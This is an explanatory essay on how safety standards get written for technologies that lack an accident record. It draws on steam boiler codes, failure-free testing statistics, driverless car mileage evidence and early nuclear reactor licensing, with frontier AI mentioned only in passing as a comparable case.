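# Writing safety standards for technologies with no accumulated field failure history

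## Why safety standards usually follow accidents, and what is missing without them

A safety standard is a document from a recognised body that sets out requirements or guidance to keep a product or activity from harming people. Most are based on field failure history, the record of accidents, near misses and hours of exposure that a technology builds up in real use. Drafters study what went wrong and write rules to prevent it. Some technologies need rules before they have such a record. Regulators had to license nuclear power reactors, and later driverless cars, with few or no accidents to learn from. People now writing rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, face much the same difficulty.

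### The boiler code

The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a typical example of a safety standard that followed accidents. Steam boilers powered American mills, riverboats and locomotives through the nineteenth century, and they often exploded. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, a reprint from March 1881, gives an insurance company's count for 1880: 170 explosions, 259 people dead and 555 injured. ASME was founded in 1880, and more than 2,000 boilers exploded over the next decade, according to its *The True Harnessing of Steam*. By 1890 about 100,000 boilers were in service, and a typical working pressure was 80 pounds per square inch, up from 30 in 1850.

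On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded in the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The four-storey building collapsed, broken gas lines fed the fire, and 58 people died. Canavan (2018), in *The Grover Disaster*, reports 150 injured, while ASME's *Engineering History* reports 117. In response, Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. ASME formed its own committee in 1911 and published the first edition of its code, dated 1914, in 1915.

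Engineers knew that boilers could explode before the Brockton disaster. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, an insurer drew up specifications in 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them a year later. The disaster prompted the push to make law, but agreement was still difficult. ASME's committee included an insurance engineer, two professors, a steel producer and two boiler manufacturers, but other manufacturers objected to limits on pressure, and one Philadelphia engineer wrote to the society in 1914 to protest against "propaganda for state control of boiler design". A long list of accidents is therefore not enough to produce a standard, though it gives the people negotiating one evidence to argue from.

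### What drafters get from a failure record

The most obvious thing is a list of hazards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in the definition of ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization and IEC the International Electrotechnical Commission.) For boilers the list existed by 1866. Edward Marten, chief engineer of a British boiler insurer, had collected every report of an explosion since 1800 that he could find, 1,046 in all, with 4,076 deaths. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, sorted them by cause:

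| Cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Too uncertain to classify | 397 |
| Wear, corrosion, deteriorated plates or rivets | 145 |
| Excess pressure, from wedged or overweighted safety valves or other carelessness | 137 |
| Faulty construction or neglected repair | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes | 119 |
| Shortage of water, deposits that kept water off the plates, or bad setting over the fire | 114 |
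| Lightning, fire in the building, gas in the flues | 9 |

Marten admitted that many of the assigned causes were probably wrong, but most rows point to a remedy, such as regular inspection for corrosion or strengthening rings around long tubes. The record also helped discredit wrong theories. Many people believed that steam in a boiler could split into its constituent gases and detonate. In 1866 a jury still blamed this for an explosion in Leicester, though the real cause seems to have been a manhole that weakened the shell. A team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had also disproved the theory by experiment in the 1830s, blowing up test boilers in a quarry (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*).

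A record also gives frequencies if someone has counted exposure as well as accidents. ISO/IEC define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and a count of explosions alone doesn't give a probability. Of the 170 American boiler explosions in 1880, 47 were in sawmills and other woodworking mills and 10 were in breweries, distilleries and similar works. Without knowing how many boilers each group was running, we can't tell whether a sawmill's boiler was more dangerous. Langlois and colleagues could calculate a death rate for steamboats on the western rivers because economic historians had estimated the traffic. Deaths from boiler explosions fell from 1.15 per million person-miles in 1830, the worst year of the series, to 0.04 in 1860.

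Drafters also need to know whether a remedy works, and for that a long record matters more than a large one. Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838 and 1852, and the rate of explosions per person-mile fell by more than half in the year after each. But Langlois and colleagues, who analyzed the whole series statistically from its start in 1825, credit only the second law with a marked effect, and even that added to a decline that had begun before Congress first acted. Both laws would have looked successful if the figures had started in 1838.

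The last thing a history of use provides is a level of risk that the public already accepts. No product is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, is acceptable. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. When drafters or regulators turn it into a test for release, it becomes an acceptance criterion, the level of risk or performance at which a system may go into use. A history of use gives them some idea of where to set that level. Passengers travelled about 31 million miles on the western steamboats in 1825 and more than 1.9 billion in 1860, at a risk of death by explosion which Langlois and colleagues place in the same range as that of car travel for most of the twentieth century. People evidently accepted this risk, in the sense that they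 kept buying tickets. Legislators were less consistent. The House of Representatives acted in 1838 after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and the historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, thought that the shock of single disasters moved legislators more than any calculation of total losses. A record therefore shows only roughly what risk people tolerate, but without one, drafters have little except opinion to go on.

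### Three ways of having no record

ISO/IEC tell drafters to begin by gathering accident data and other relevant information. They also caution that a product with no incident history, or with few and mild accidents, is not necessarily low-risk, which matters a good deal for new technologies. An incident record can be missing for three reasons, each requiring a different remedy.

The clearest case is a product that nobody has used yet. There are no accidents and no exposure, so drafters have to work out the hazards from the design, experiments, or similar products. The designers of the first power reactors were in this position.

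Another product may be in use, but for too short a time or in too small numbers for its rare harms to appear. Individual boiler owners had this problem, even though the overall record of boilers was enormous. By ASME's figures, roughly one American boiler in 500 exploded each year in the 1880s. A factory owner who ran five of them for twenty years had about a four in five chance of never seeing an explosion, and could easily have concluded that the danger was exaggerated. Some hazards also need time to develop. Two boilers at Aberaman in Wales exploded together in 1864 after sixteen years of work. Corrosion destroyed them, and it had started about eight years earlier, when the owners began to feed them water from iron mines. A trial lasting a year or two would not have revealed it. Marten reports that engineers had until recently thought the multitubular boiler of the locomotive type almost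 absolutely safe from explosion. Its barrel proved prone to furrowing, corrosion that cuts deep narrow grooves along lines of strain, and many locomotive boilers had exploded by the time he wrote.

Finally, a product can have a long history that mostly covers different designs. Marten's early entries include cast-iron boilers, which burst into many flying pieces, and an engineer in 1866 could learn rather little from them about a wrought-iron boiler at several times the pressure. Steamboat engines were easier to learn from, because by the end of the 1830s builders had settled on one basic design and improved it in small steps. They could then learn from each explosion about a machine they were still making. By contrast, a manufacturer can replace the driving software of a whole fleet overnight, and the miles driven before the update are evidence about the old version.

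Data on a new product will eventually accumulate if the product stays the same, though accidents may happen in the meantime. If the product changes faster than its rare failures occur, waiting may never produce enough data, unless someone can show that data from older versions still apply.

### How a committee makes a standard

Committees usually write international standards by consensus, following the joint procedures in ISO/IEC (2026). A proposer, commonly a national standards body, suggests a project. It goes ahead if two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and at least four or five of them promise experts. A working group of those experts writes a working draft. The committee then circulates a committee draft to the national bodies, normally for eight weeks, and must respond to every comment. Further drafts follow until the chair judges that there is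 consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues by any important part of the interests concerned. Objectors have a right to be heard but cannot veto a draft.

All national bodies then have twelve weeks to vote on an enquiry draft, which passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the committee makes technical changes afterwards, it normally puts a final draft to another vote of six weeks. ISO and IEC cancel projects that take more than three years to reach this last stage, though they can extend the deadline once by up to a year. After publication, the committee must review the standard within five years and confirm, revise or withdraw it. Other standards bodies work through broadly similar stages, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British information service.

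The procedure measures agreement among informed people but does not separately test whether they are right. For boilers, the accident record provided much of that test. For immature technologies, committees can open a preliminary project without target dates for the later stages, but it lapses after two years if nobody turns it into a formal proposal.

A committee facing an urgent market need can instead issue a publicly available specification, either as a forerunner of a full standard or by adopting a text from an outside organisation. Like a standard, it can contain requirements. Publication needs only a simple majority of the participating members voting, and ISO/IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject. Within six years, the committee must convert the specification into another kind of document, or it is automatically withdrawn.

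A standard binds no one until a legislature writes it into law, a regulator requires it, or the parties to a contract agree to follow it. The boiler code went mainly through legislatures, one state at a time, which caused confusion for a while. Brennan quotes an official who had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps on it. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which dates from 1919, brought the state authorities together to enforce a single code. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 American states and all Canadian provinces have now adopted parts of the code by law. Accidents went on prompting boiler laws long after 1915. The National Board (2005) used its magazine to thank the family of Tommy Jarvis, a boiler operator who had died that March in an explosion in Columbia, for promoting a Boiler Safety Act where earlier bills had failed.

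### Kinds of rule, and what stands in for the record

Safety standards contain three kinds of rule. A prescriptive rule specifies a design feature, test or procedure the developer must use, for example that every bicycle must have two independent brakes, one for each wheel. A goal-based rule specifies the safety result and leaves the developer to choose the means and show that they work. It might require the bicycle to stop within a set distance from a set speed, with any type of brake. ISO/IEC recommend goal-based rules where possible, and use the stopping distance of a mobile machine as their own example. A process rule specifies how a company develops or manages the product, without setting a result to measure on the product itself. It might require the factory to log brake inspections and have a second engineer review each design change. Real standards mix all three, and there is disagreement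 about which kind suits a technology with no failure record.

Two more terms come up whenever a technology has little failure history. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as the type of road, the speed and the weather. A shuttle bus built to run at 20 kilometres an hour on one dry, level campus has a narrow operational design domain. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Its author has to set out each safety claim and the evidence for it, so that somebody else can look for gaps.

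Drafters without a failure record still need to identify hazards, estimate their frequencies, find some reason to trust a remedy, and set an acceptance criterion. In the rules for reactors, driver assistance, driverless cars and machine learning in aircraft, they have mostly turned to four substitutes. They have used expert judgement, sometimes through expert elicitation, a formal procedure in which specialists estimate probabilities or quantities and state their uncertainty. They have borrowed statistics from older technologies, such as the failure rates of ordinary pumps and valves or the crash rates of human drivers. They have restricted scope, allowing a system to operate only in certain conditions or only where its failure would do limited harm. They have also asked developers for structured arguments, the best known of which is the safety case.

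## What failure-free testing can and cannot prove

The obvious remedy for a missing failure record is to build one before release by running the new system for a long time under supervision and counting its failures. The best possible result is no failures. How much that proves depends mostly on how long the test lasted, and the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

### The rule of three

If a car has fatal accidents independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per mile, the chance that it covers n miles without one is e^(−rn). When one fatal accident is expected over that distance (rn = 1), there is still a 37% chance of no fatal accident. When three are expected (rn = 3), the chance is 5%.

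If a car's true failure rate were 3/n per mile or higher, it would complete n miles without a failure at most 5% of the time. A tester who has seen n failure-free miles can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three (the 3 is rounded from 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20). For example, a million failure-free miles support a claim of fewer than three failures per million miles. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same arithmetic works for hours, flights or emergency stops. It is the basis for the mileage formula in the driver-assistance standard ISO 21448 and for some sample sizes for neural networks in aircraft.

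The 95% means that, of the cars at or above the limit, at most one in twenty will pass the test. It is not the probability that this particular car is safe, which also depends on what else we know about the car.

### How far a driverless car would have to go

In 2013, Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse. The distance is about 275 million miles, which is three divided by the 2013 death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover it. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, adds that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks. But a fleet of that size amounts to a commercial launch,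 and other road users would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected.

If one death occurs during the test, the tester must add the chance of exactly one death to the chance of none, which gives exp(−rn) × (1 + rn). This falls to 5% when rn is 4.74, so the fleet must drive about 435 million miles. With two deaths, it must drive about 578 million. Strictly, the tester should fix the permitted number of deaths in advance, because extending a failed test gives a bad car a second chance to pass.

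Good cars can also easily fail the clean-run test. A car with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of having none.

Most people want to know whether driverless cars are better than human drivers, and this takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock worked out the miles for three outcomes and three questions:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
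|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row is for a tester who also wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The hundred cars would take about 500 years to drive those 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% better, the required distance would be 215 billion miles, but it shrinks quickly as the advantage grows. A car with an 80% lower death rate would have an 87% chance of passing a 578-million-mile test that permits two deaths.

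Kalra and Paddock called their figures optimistic because they treated the human death rate as fixed and known. The rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, partly because cars had improved, and a driverless car that beats one year's average may not beat the average ten years later. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Judging by the table, however, there is more hope for injuries and crashes, which are common enough for a large fleet to measure within a few years.

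### A billion hours

Aviation sets a much harder target. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this target is less extreme than it sounds. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

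A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, a single unit would have to run without failure for three times as long. In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli used a stricter requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour flights. One unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Ten thousand units running together would still need 114 years, and Butler and Finelli remark that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten.

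Engineers have tried several ways round this. One is to find and fix faults during the test, then extrapolate from the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose expected time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. Total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364, so each gain took more testing than the one before, because faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first six bugs removed from an experimental program. On that trend, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

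Redundancy improves reliability less than a simple calculation suggests. In a typical design, three teams each write a version of the program, and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are difficult, and different programmers get them wrong. A test of feasible length cannot establish independence either. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the developer could easily overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of hundreds.

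Faster testing helps with systems that seldom receive inputs. If a safety system receives one input a month and a tester can try ten a second, then by Butler and Finelli's formula, sixteen days of testing would cover the same aviation target. A flight-control computer already handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testing at that rate saves no time. Simulators have become much cheaper since Butler and Finelli's paper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The doubt is then about the simulator and the program that judges whether each result was correct.

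### Even odds

The rule of three sets a limit on the failure rate. A passenger may prefer to know how likely the system is to keep working, which Littlewood and Strigini calculated using Bayesian inference. An assessor starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the prior, and revises it as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who has no opinion beforehand and so treats every failure rate as equally likely. For this assessor, the chance that a system survives another s hours after t hours without failure is t / (t + s).

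If s equals t, the chance is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. It has a 95% chance of lasting another 53 hours and about a one-in-eleven chance of lasting another 10,000. An assessor would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to get even odds of a billion more.

An assessor has some reason to trust an aircraft computer before testing it, because experienced engineers built it under strict procedures. Littlewood and Strigini agree, but they show how strong that prior trust would have to be. If an assessor wants even odds of a million trouble-free hours but is prepared to test for only a thousand, the assessor must more or less believe in the million hours from the start, because the test adds very little evidence.

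### What prior evidence can add

Engineers can rarely state a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, but they may be able to justify one or two points on it. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) considered the simple case of an expert who is not certain of a claim about a system. In conservative Bayesian inference, the method for dealing with such partial beliefs, the assessor takes the few beliefs the expert can defend and fills in the rest of the prior in the way least favourable to the system.

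Suppose that, before any test, engineers can justify 90% confidence that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, but can say nothing about the remaining 10%. The least favourable assumption is a 90% chance that the car's rate is exactly a tenth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect. The odds that the car is no worse than a human driver then start at 9 to 1. Each mile without a death improves these odds, because a more dangerous car would be less likely to complete it without one. After n such miles, the odds have grown by a factor of exp(0.981 × n / 100 million), where 0.981 is the difference between the two death rates, 1.09 and 0.109 per 100 million miles. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 76 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million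 by the rule of three.

This large reduction in test miles comes entirely from the 90% prior. If the engineers had started with 50%, the same calculation would require 300 million miles, more than the rule of three requires. With 95%, they would need no test at all, so an assessor who accepts the prior too easily can license almost any system.

So the prior needs its own evidence. In older branches of engineering, this comes from well-tested theory, safety margins, and designs that change little between generations. An engineer can build a bridge for twice the expected load, but software often has no equivalent of load, because a program may handle a million inputs correctly and fail on one that looks no different. A company may instead offer its development method as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nobody knew anything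 about it beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is 11 in 12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. The calculation also assumes that somebody had verified the first ten successes, which testing cannot do for requirements of this kind.

Nearly twenty years later they found that the profession had collected little evidence on whether its recommended practices work. For example, nobody was recording how often a property that developers had "proved" about their software later turned out to be false. Bishop and colleagues expected expert judgement to remain important in such assessments. A test can't replace the drafter's judgement, because interpreting the test also takes judgement, but the method at least shows how much.

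Some engineers thought people should stop asking for software failure probabilities because they encourage self-deception. Others defended certifying aircraft software based on how developers wrote it, on the grounds that testing could not prove the required reliability. Littlewood and Strigini accept neither position. They argue that a calculation is useful if it reveals low confidence before deployment. Society can then keep the system out of use, knowingly accept the uncertainty, or set a less demanding requirement for its first years of operation. They regard this choice as a political decision about acceptable risk.

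### Updates and unfamiliar conditions

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Repairing a failure usually improves the system, but it can also introduce a new fault, which could in principle make the system worse by any amount. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that, for safety-critical software, the only way to regain confidence from testing is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. A cautious assessor would therefore reset the count to zero after each update. Any argument for counting miles from earlier versions is also a kind of prior.

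The calculations also assume that test conditions resemble conditions in use. A system's reliability depends on its environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for converting a result from one environment into a prediction for another. Suppose a driverless car was never tested in heavy snow, and snow will make up 1% of its miles in service. If its death rate in snow is a hundred times the human average, those miles alone will bring its overall death rate up to the human level. Driving 275 million miles on dry roads without a death would not reveal this risk.

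Human drivers' crash rates differ widely even among dry American cities. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis, publishes these rates for the kinds of streets it serves. In San Francisco, 6.71 vehicles per million miles are in a crash that injures somebody, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet that drove as well as the average human could move from San Francisco to Phoenix and appear to have cut its injury crash rate by 71%.

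### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its record is now the best test of what mileage can prove about safety. The company's update of 24 September 2026 (Waymo, 2026) covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

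Waymo gives the percentage reduction for each kind of crash and the number of crashes avoided, from which the underlying counts follow. The intervals below are exact 95% limits for Waymo's count, with the human figure taken as fixed:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
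| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance alone can't explain differences this large, but there are still doubts about the comparison itself. Many human crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes using a national estimate that 32% go unreported, which may not fit each city. It doesn't adjust the other two rows for underreporting, which probably understates its advantage there. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

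The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. It read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

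The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Driverless taxis also often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo replies to the second point that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the injury figures. The freeway gap remains because Waymo's own comparison covers only surface streets. None of its cities has much snow, either.

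Waymo also pools the miles of all its software versions. It defends this as normal in vehicle safety research, where studies of automatic braking often combine data from several manufacturers. It relies on a separate safety case to approve each release. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how Waymo's cars have affected road safety so far, but it provides much less evidence about the version now on the road. Waymo added about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If one version had driven all of them without a death, the rule of three would only show that its death rate was below 5.9 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times Kalra and Paddock's figure for human drivers.

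Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It counts deaths together with serious injuries, and the 95% reduction applies to the combined category. This doesn't show that deaths alone have fallen by as much, since only a small part of the 58 expected crashes would have been fatal. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about familiar kinds of accident, but they cannot reveal new kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

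The total of 271.3 million miles is almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock required for a fleet with no deaths. Their human death rate is only roughly comparable, because it covers freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts vehicles in crashes. If we use it anyway and assume Waymo's true death rate is 80% lower, the fleet would need the 578 million miles worked out above to have a good chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers. At its spring 2026 pace, it would reach that distance around the start of 2028, if miles from all software versions are counted together.

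## Nuclear reactors: accidents imagined in advance and probabilities taken from experts

The regulators who licensed the first nuclear power stations could not gather evidence as Waymo does. They had only a handful of reactors, mostly military or experimental, and nobody wanted to learn the failure rate from accidents. McCullough, Mills and Teller explained in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a conference paper from the mid-1950s, that serious reactor accidents had hardly happened, so judgement had to replace the kind of statistics insurers use. McCullough chaired the committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on reactor safety. All three thought luck had played a part in the clean record, and they wanted operators to be as careful after ten years of safe running as on the first day.

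*WASH-1400*, a history written for the AEC's successor (Bartel, 2016), describes the earliest rule from Teller's committee, proposed in the late 1940s. The radius of the area to keep clear of residents, in miles, was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, where the government made plutonium, needed five miles. The committee openly attributed its caution to how little it knew. When it drew circles around all the Hanford reactors, they crossed the boundary of that enormous site. A large modern power reactor, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would need 17 miles, but power companies wanted to build near their customers.

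### The worst accident anyone would believe

In 1957 the AEC published its first study of what an accident at a large power reactor could do, usually known by its report number, WASH-740. The analysts assumed a reactor that produced 500 megawatts of heat and, according to the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007), stood 30 miles upwind of a major city. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the worst result as 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and 7 billion dollars of damage. The AEC called such a catastrophe extremely unlikely but had no method for calculating its probability. Bartel reports that some specialists it consulted refused to give a number, because any number would suggest that the probability could be known.

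Reviewers therefore based their rules on the consequences of an accident. They chose a "maximum credible accident", the worst one they thought could happen, and asked whether the public would be safe if it did. *The Commercial Demand is Born*, an online history of the period, describes how Dr. Beck, an AEC official, turned this into a calculation for choosing sites. The AEC adopted a siting rule based on this approach in 1962. Under its guidance, an applicant assumed that the core melted and released all its radioactive noble gases, half its iodine and 1% of its solid fission products into the containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The applicant also assumed that the containment held but leaked slowly, at the rate its designers had specified, and then calculated how the wind would carry the leak and what dose people would receive.

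The rule set the boundaries by dose. A person standing for two hours at the edge of the exclusion area, the land the operator controls, could receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body, five times today's annual limit for American radiation workers. The same limit applied at the edge of a wider low-population zone to someone who stayed until the whole cloud had passed. Since the dose is proportional to the leak, a developer who halved the leak rate could justify building closer to a town. In effect, engineers could reduce leakage instead of keeping the distance that Teller's formula had required.

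But it depended on the containment surviving. By the later 1960s, companies were ordering reactors several times larger than the early ones, and reviewers doubted that any building would hold a melted core of that size, so they focused on keeping the core from melting.

### From an imagined accident to a pump

A design-basis accident is one that the designer must assume will happen and must show the plant can survive. Reviewers use engineering judgement to choose a list of these accidents. According to Bartel, the AEC's list included the loss of outside electricity but left out a meteor strike, which was possible but not credible enough to include.

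The best-known example is a break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. Critics questioned whether the emergency cooling system would work, and after long hearings that began in 1972 the AEC wrote a detailed rule. The designer must assume that the pipe breaks clean through, that outside electricity fails at the same time, and that the most important single component of the emergency system also fails. Under these assumptions, the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel must stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, about 1,200 degrees Celsius. If the calculation gives 2,300, the designer has to fit larger pumps, make the emergency generators start sooner, or run the reactor at lower power. The pump capacity and starting time then become requirements that an inspector can check.

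Applying this rule doesn't require knowing how often large pipes break, which is its great advantage where there is no failure record. The temperature limit is goal-based, although the AEC also prescribed many of the assumptions in the calculation. The method's weakness is that a plant that survives every accident on the list may still fail in a way nobody listed, or through several small faults together. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, found the choice of accidents arbitrary. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, describes the alternative he proposed in 1967, which was to consider a whole range of accidents and allow a larger release of radioactivity only if it was less likely.

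Regulators guarded against accidents missing from their list with defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that no single failure harms the public. The fuel sits inside metal tubes, the tubes inside a thick steel vessel, and the vessel inside the containment. Other layers include careful operation to prevent faults, automatic systems to stop the reactor, emergency cooling if it overheats, and plans to protect or evacuate people nearby. If an unforeseen accident gets through one layer, the next might stop it. This works well as long as the layers fail for different reasons, but with little operating history it was hard to tell whether they would.

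### Trees of events

In the mid-1960s the AEC updated WASH-740 for larger reactors, and the worst case rose to 45,000 deaths. The AEC decided not to publish the update. To put the death toll in context, it hired a contractor to estimate the yearly probability of such an accident, and the estimates ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion. Bartel notes that, at the lower probability, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC did not believe the result, and the calculation had mishandled common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several parts at once, such as the same maintenance error disabling two pumps.

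The AEC still refused to release the update when Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for it in 1970, but promised a new study. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, led the new study from 1972, working with Saul Levine of the AEC and more than fifty staff and contractors. Rasmussen warned at the outset that the data might be too thin for accurate results. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the final version in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400.

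The team broke each accident into steps whose probabilities it could find or estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power station loses its outside electricity once in ten years, and that each of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start one time in fifty. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, here the loss of all emergency power, to its possible causes. Both generators may fail separately, with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or dirty fuel in a shared tank may stop both, with a probability of, say, 0.001. Either is enough to cause the failure, so the two probabilities are added, giving a total of 0.0014.

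An event tree works forwards from the first failure. After the power cut, it branches on whether the generators start and, if they don't, on whether engineers restore the supply in time. Suppose they are too late one time in ten. This sequence then leads to a core meltdown at a rate of 0.1 × 0.0014 × 0.1, or 0.000014 per year, about once in 71,000 years. An analyst who forgot the dirty fuel would have estimated once in 250,000 years. The team repeated the exercise for each sequence it thought important and added up the results.

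The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) estimated that a reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, so a country with 100 reactors could expect one about every two centuries. This was more often than most engineers had thought, but the study found that most melts would do far less harm than WASH-740 had suggested. It also found that small leaks and ordinary disturbances mattered more than the large pipe break the rules had focused on. Many of the inputs came from other industries, such as failure rates for similar valves and pumps. Where there were no such statistics, the team relied on engineers' opinions.

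### What the Lewis review found

The executive summary was worded with far more certainty than the study itself. In it, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission told readers that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. After complaints in Congress, the commission asked seven specialists led by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the use of event and fault trees but criticised much of what the study team had done with them.

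The reviewers could not say whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error was too small. The study claimed accuracy within a factor of five either way, a range from one melt in 4,000 reactor-years to one in 100,000. But it had examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to about a hundred, which differed in important ways. Some probability distributions were based on a few data points. The reviewers were also not convinced by the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

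Lewis and colleagues most harshly criticised the study's treatment of the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. The study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. Each rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in a hundred takes the others with it, all three fail once in a million. The team had little evidence for choosing between these figures, so it multiplied them and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. A plain average would have given about one in two million, which is 500 times higher. They wrote that the arbitrariness of this method "boggles the mind".

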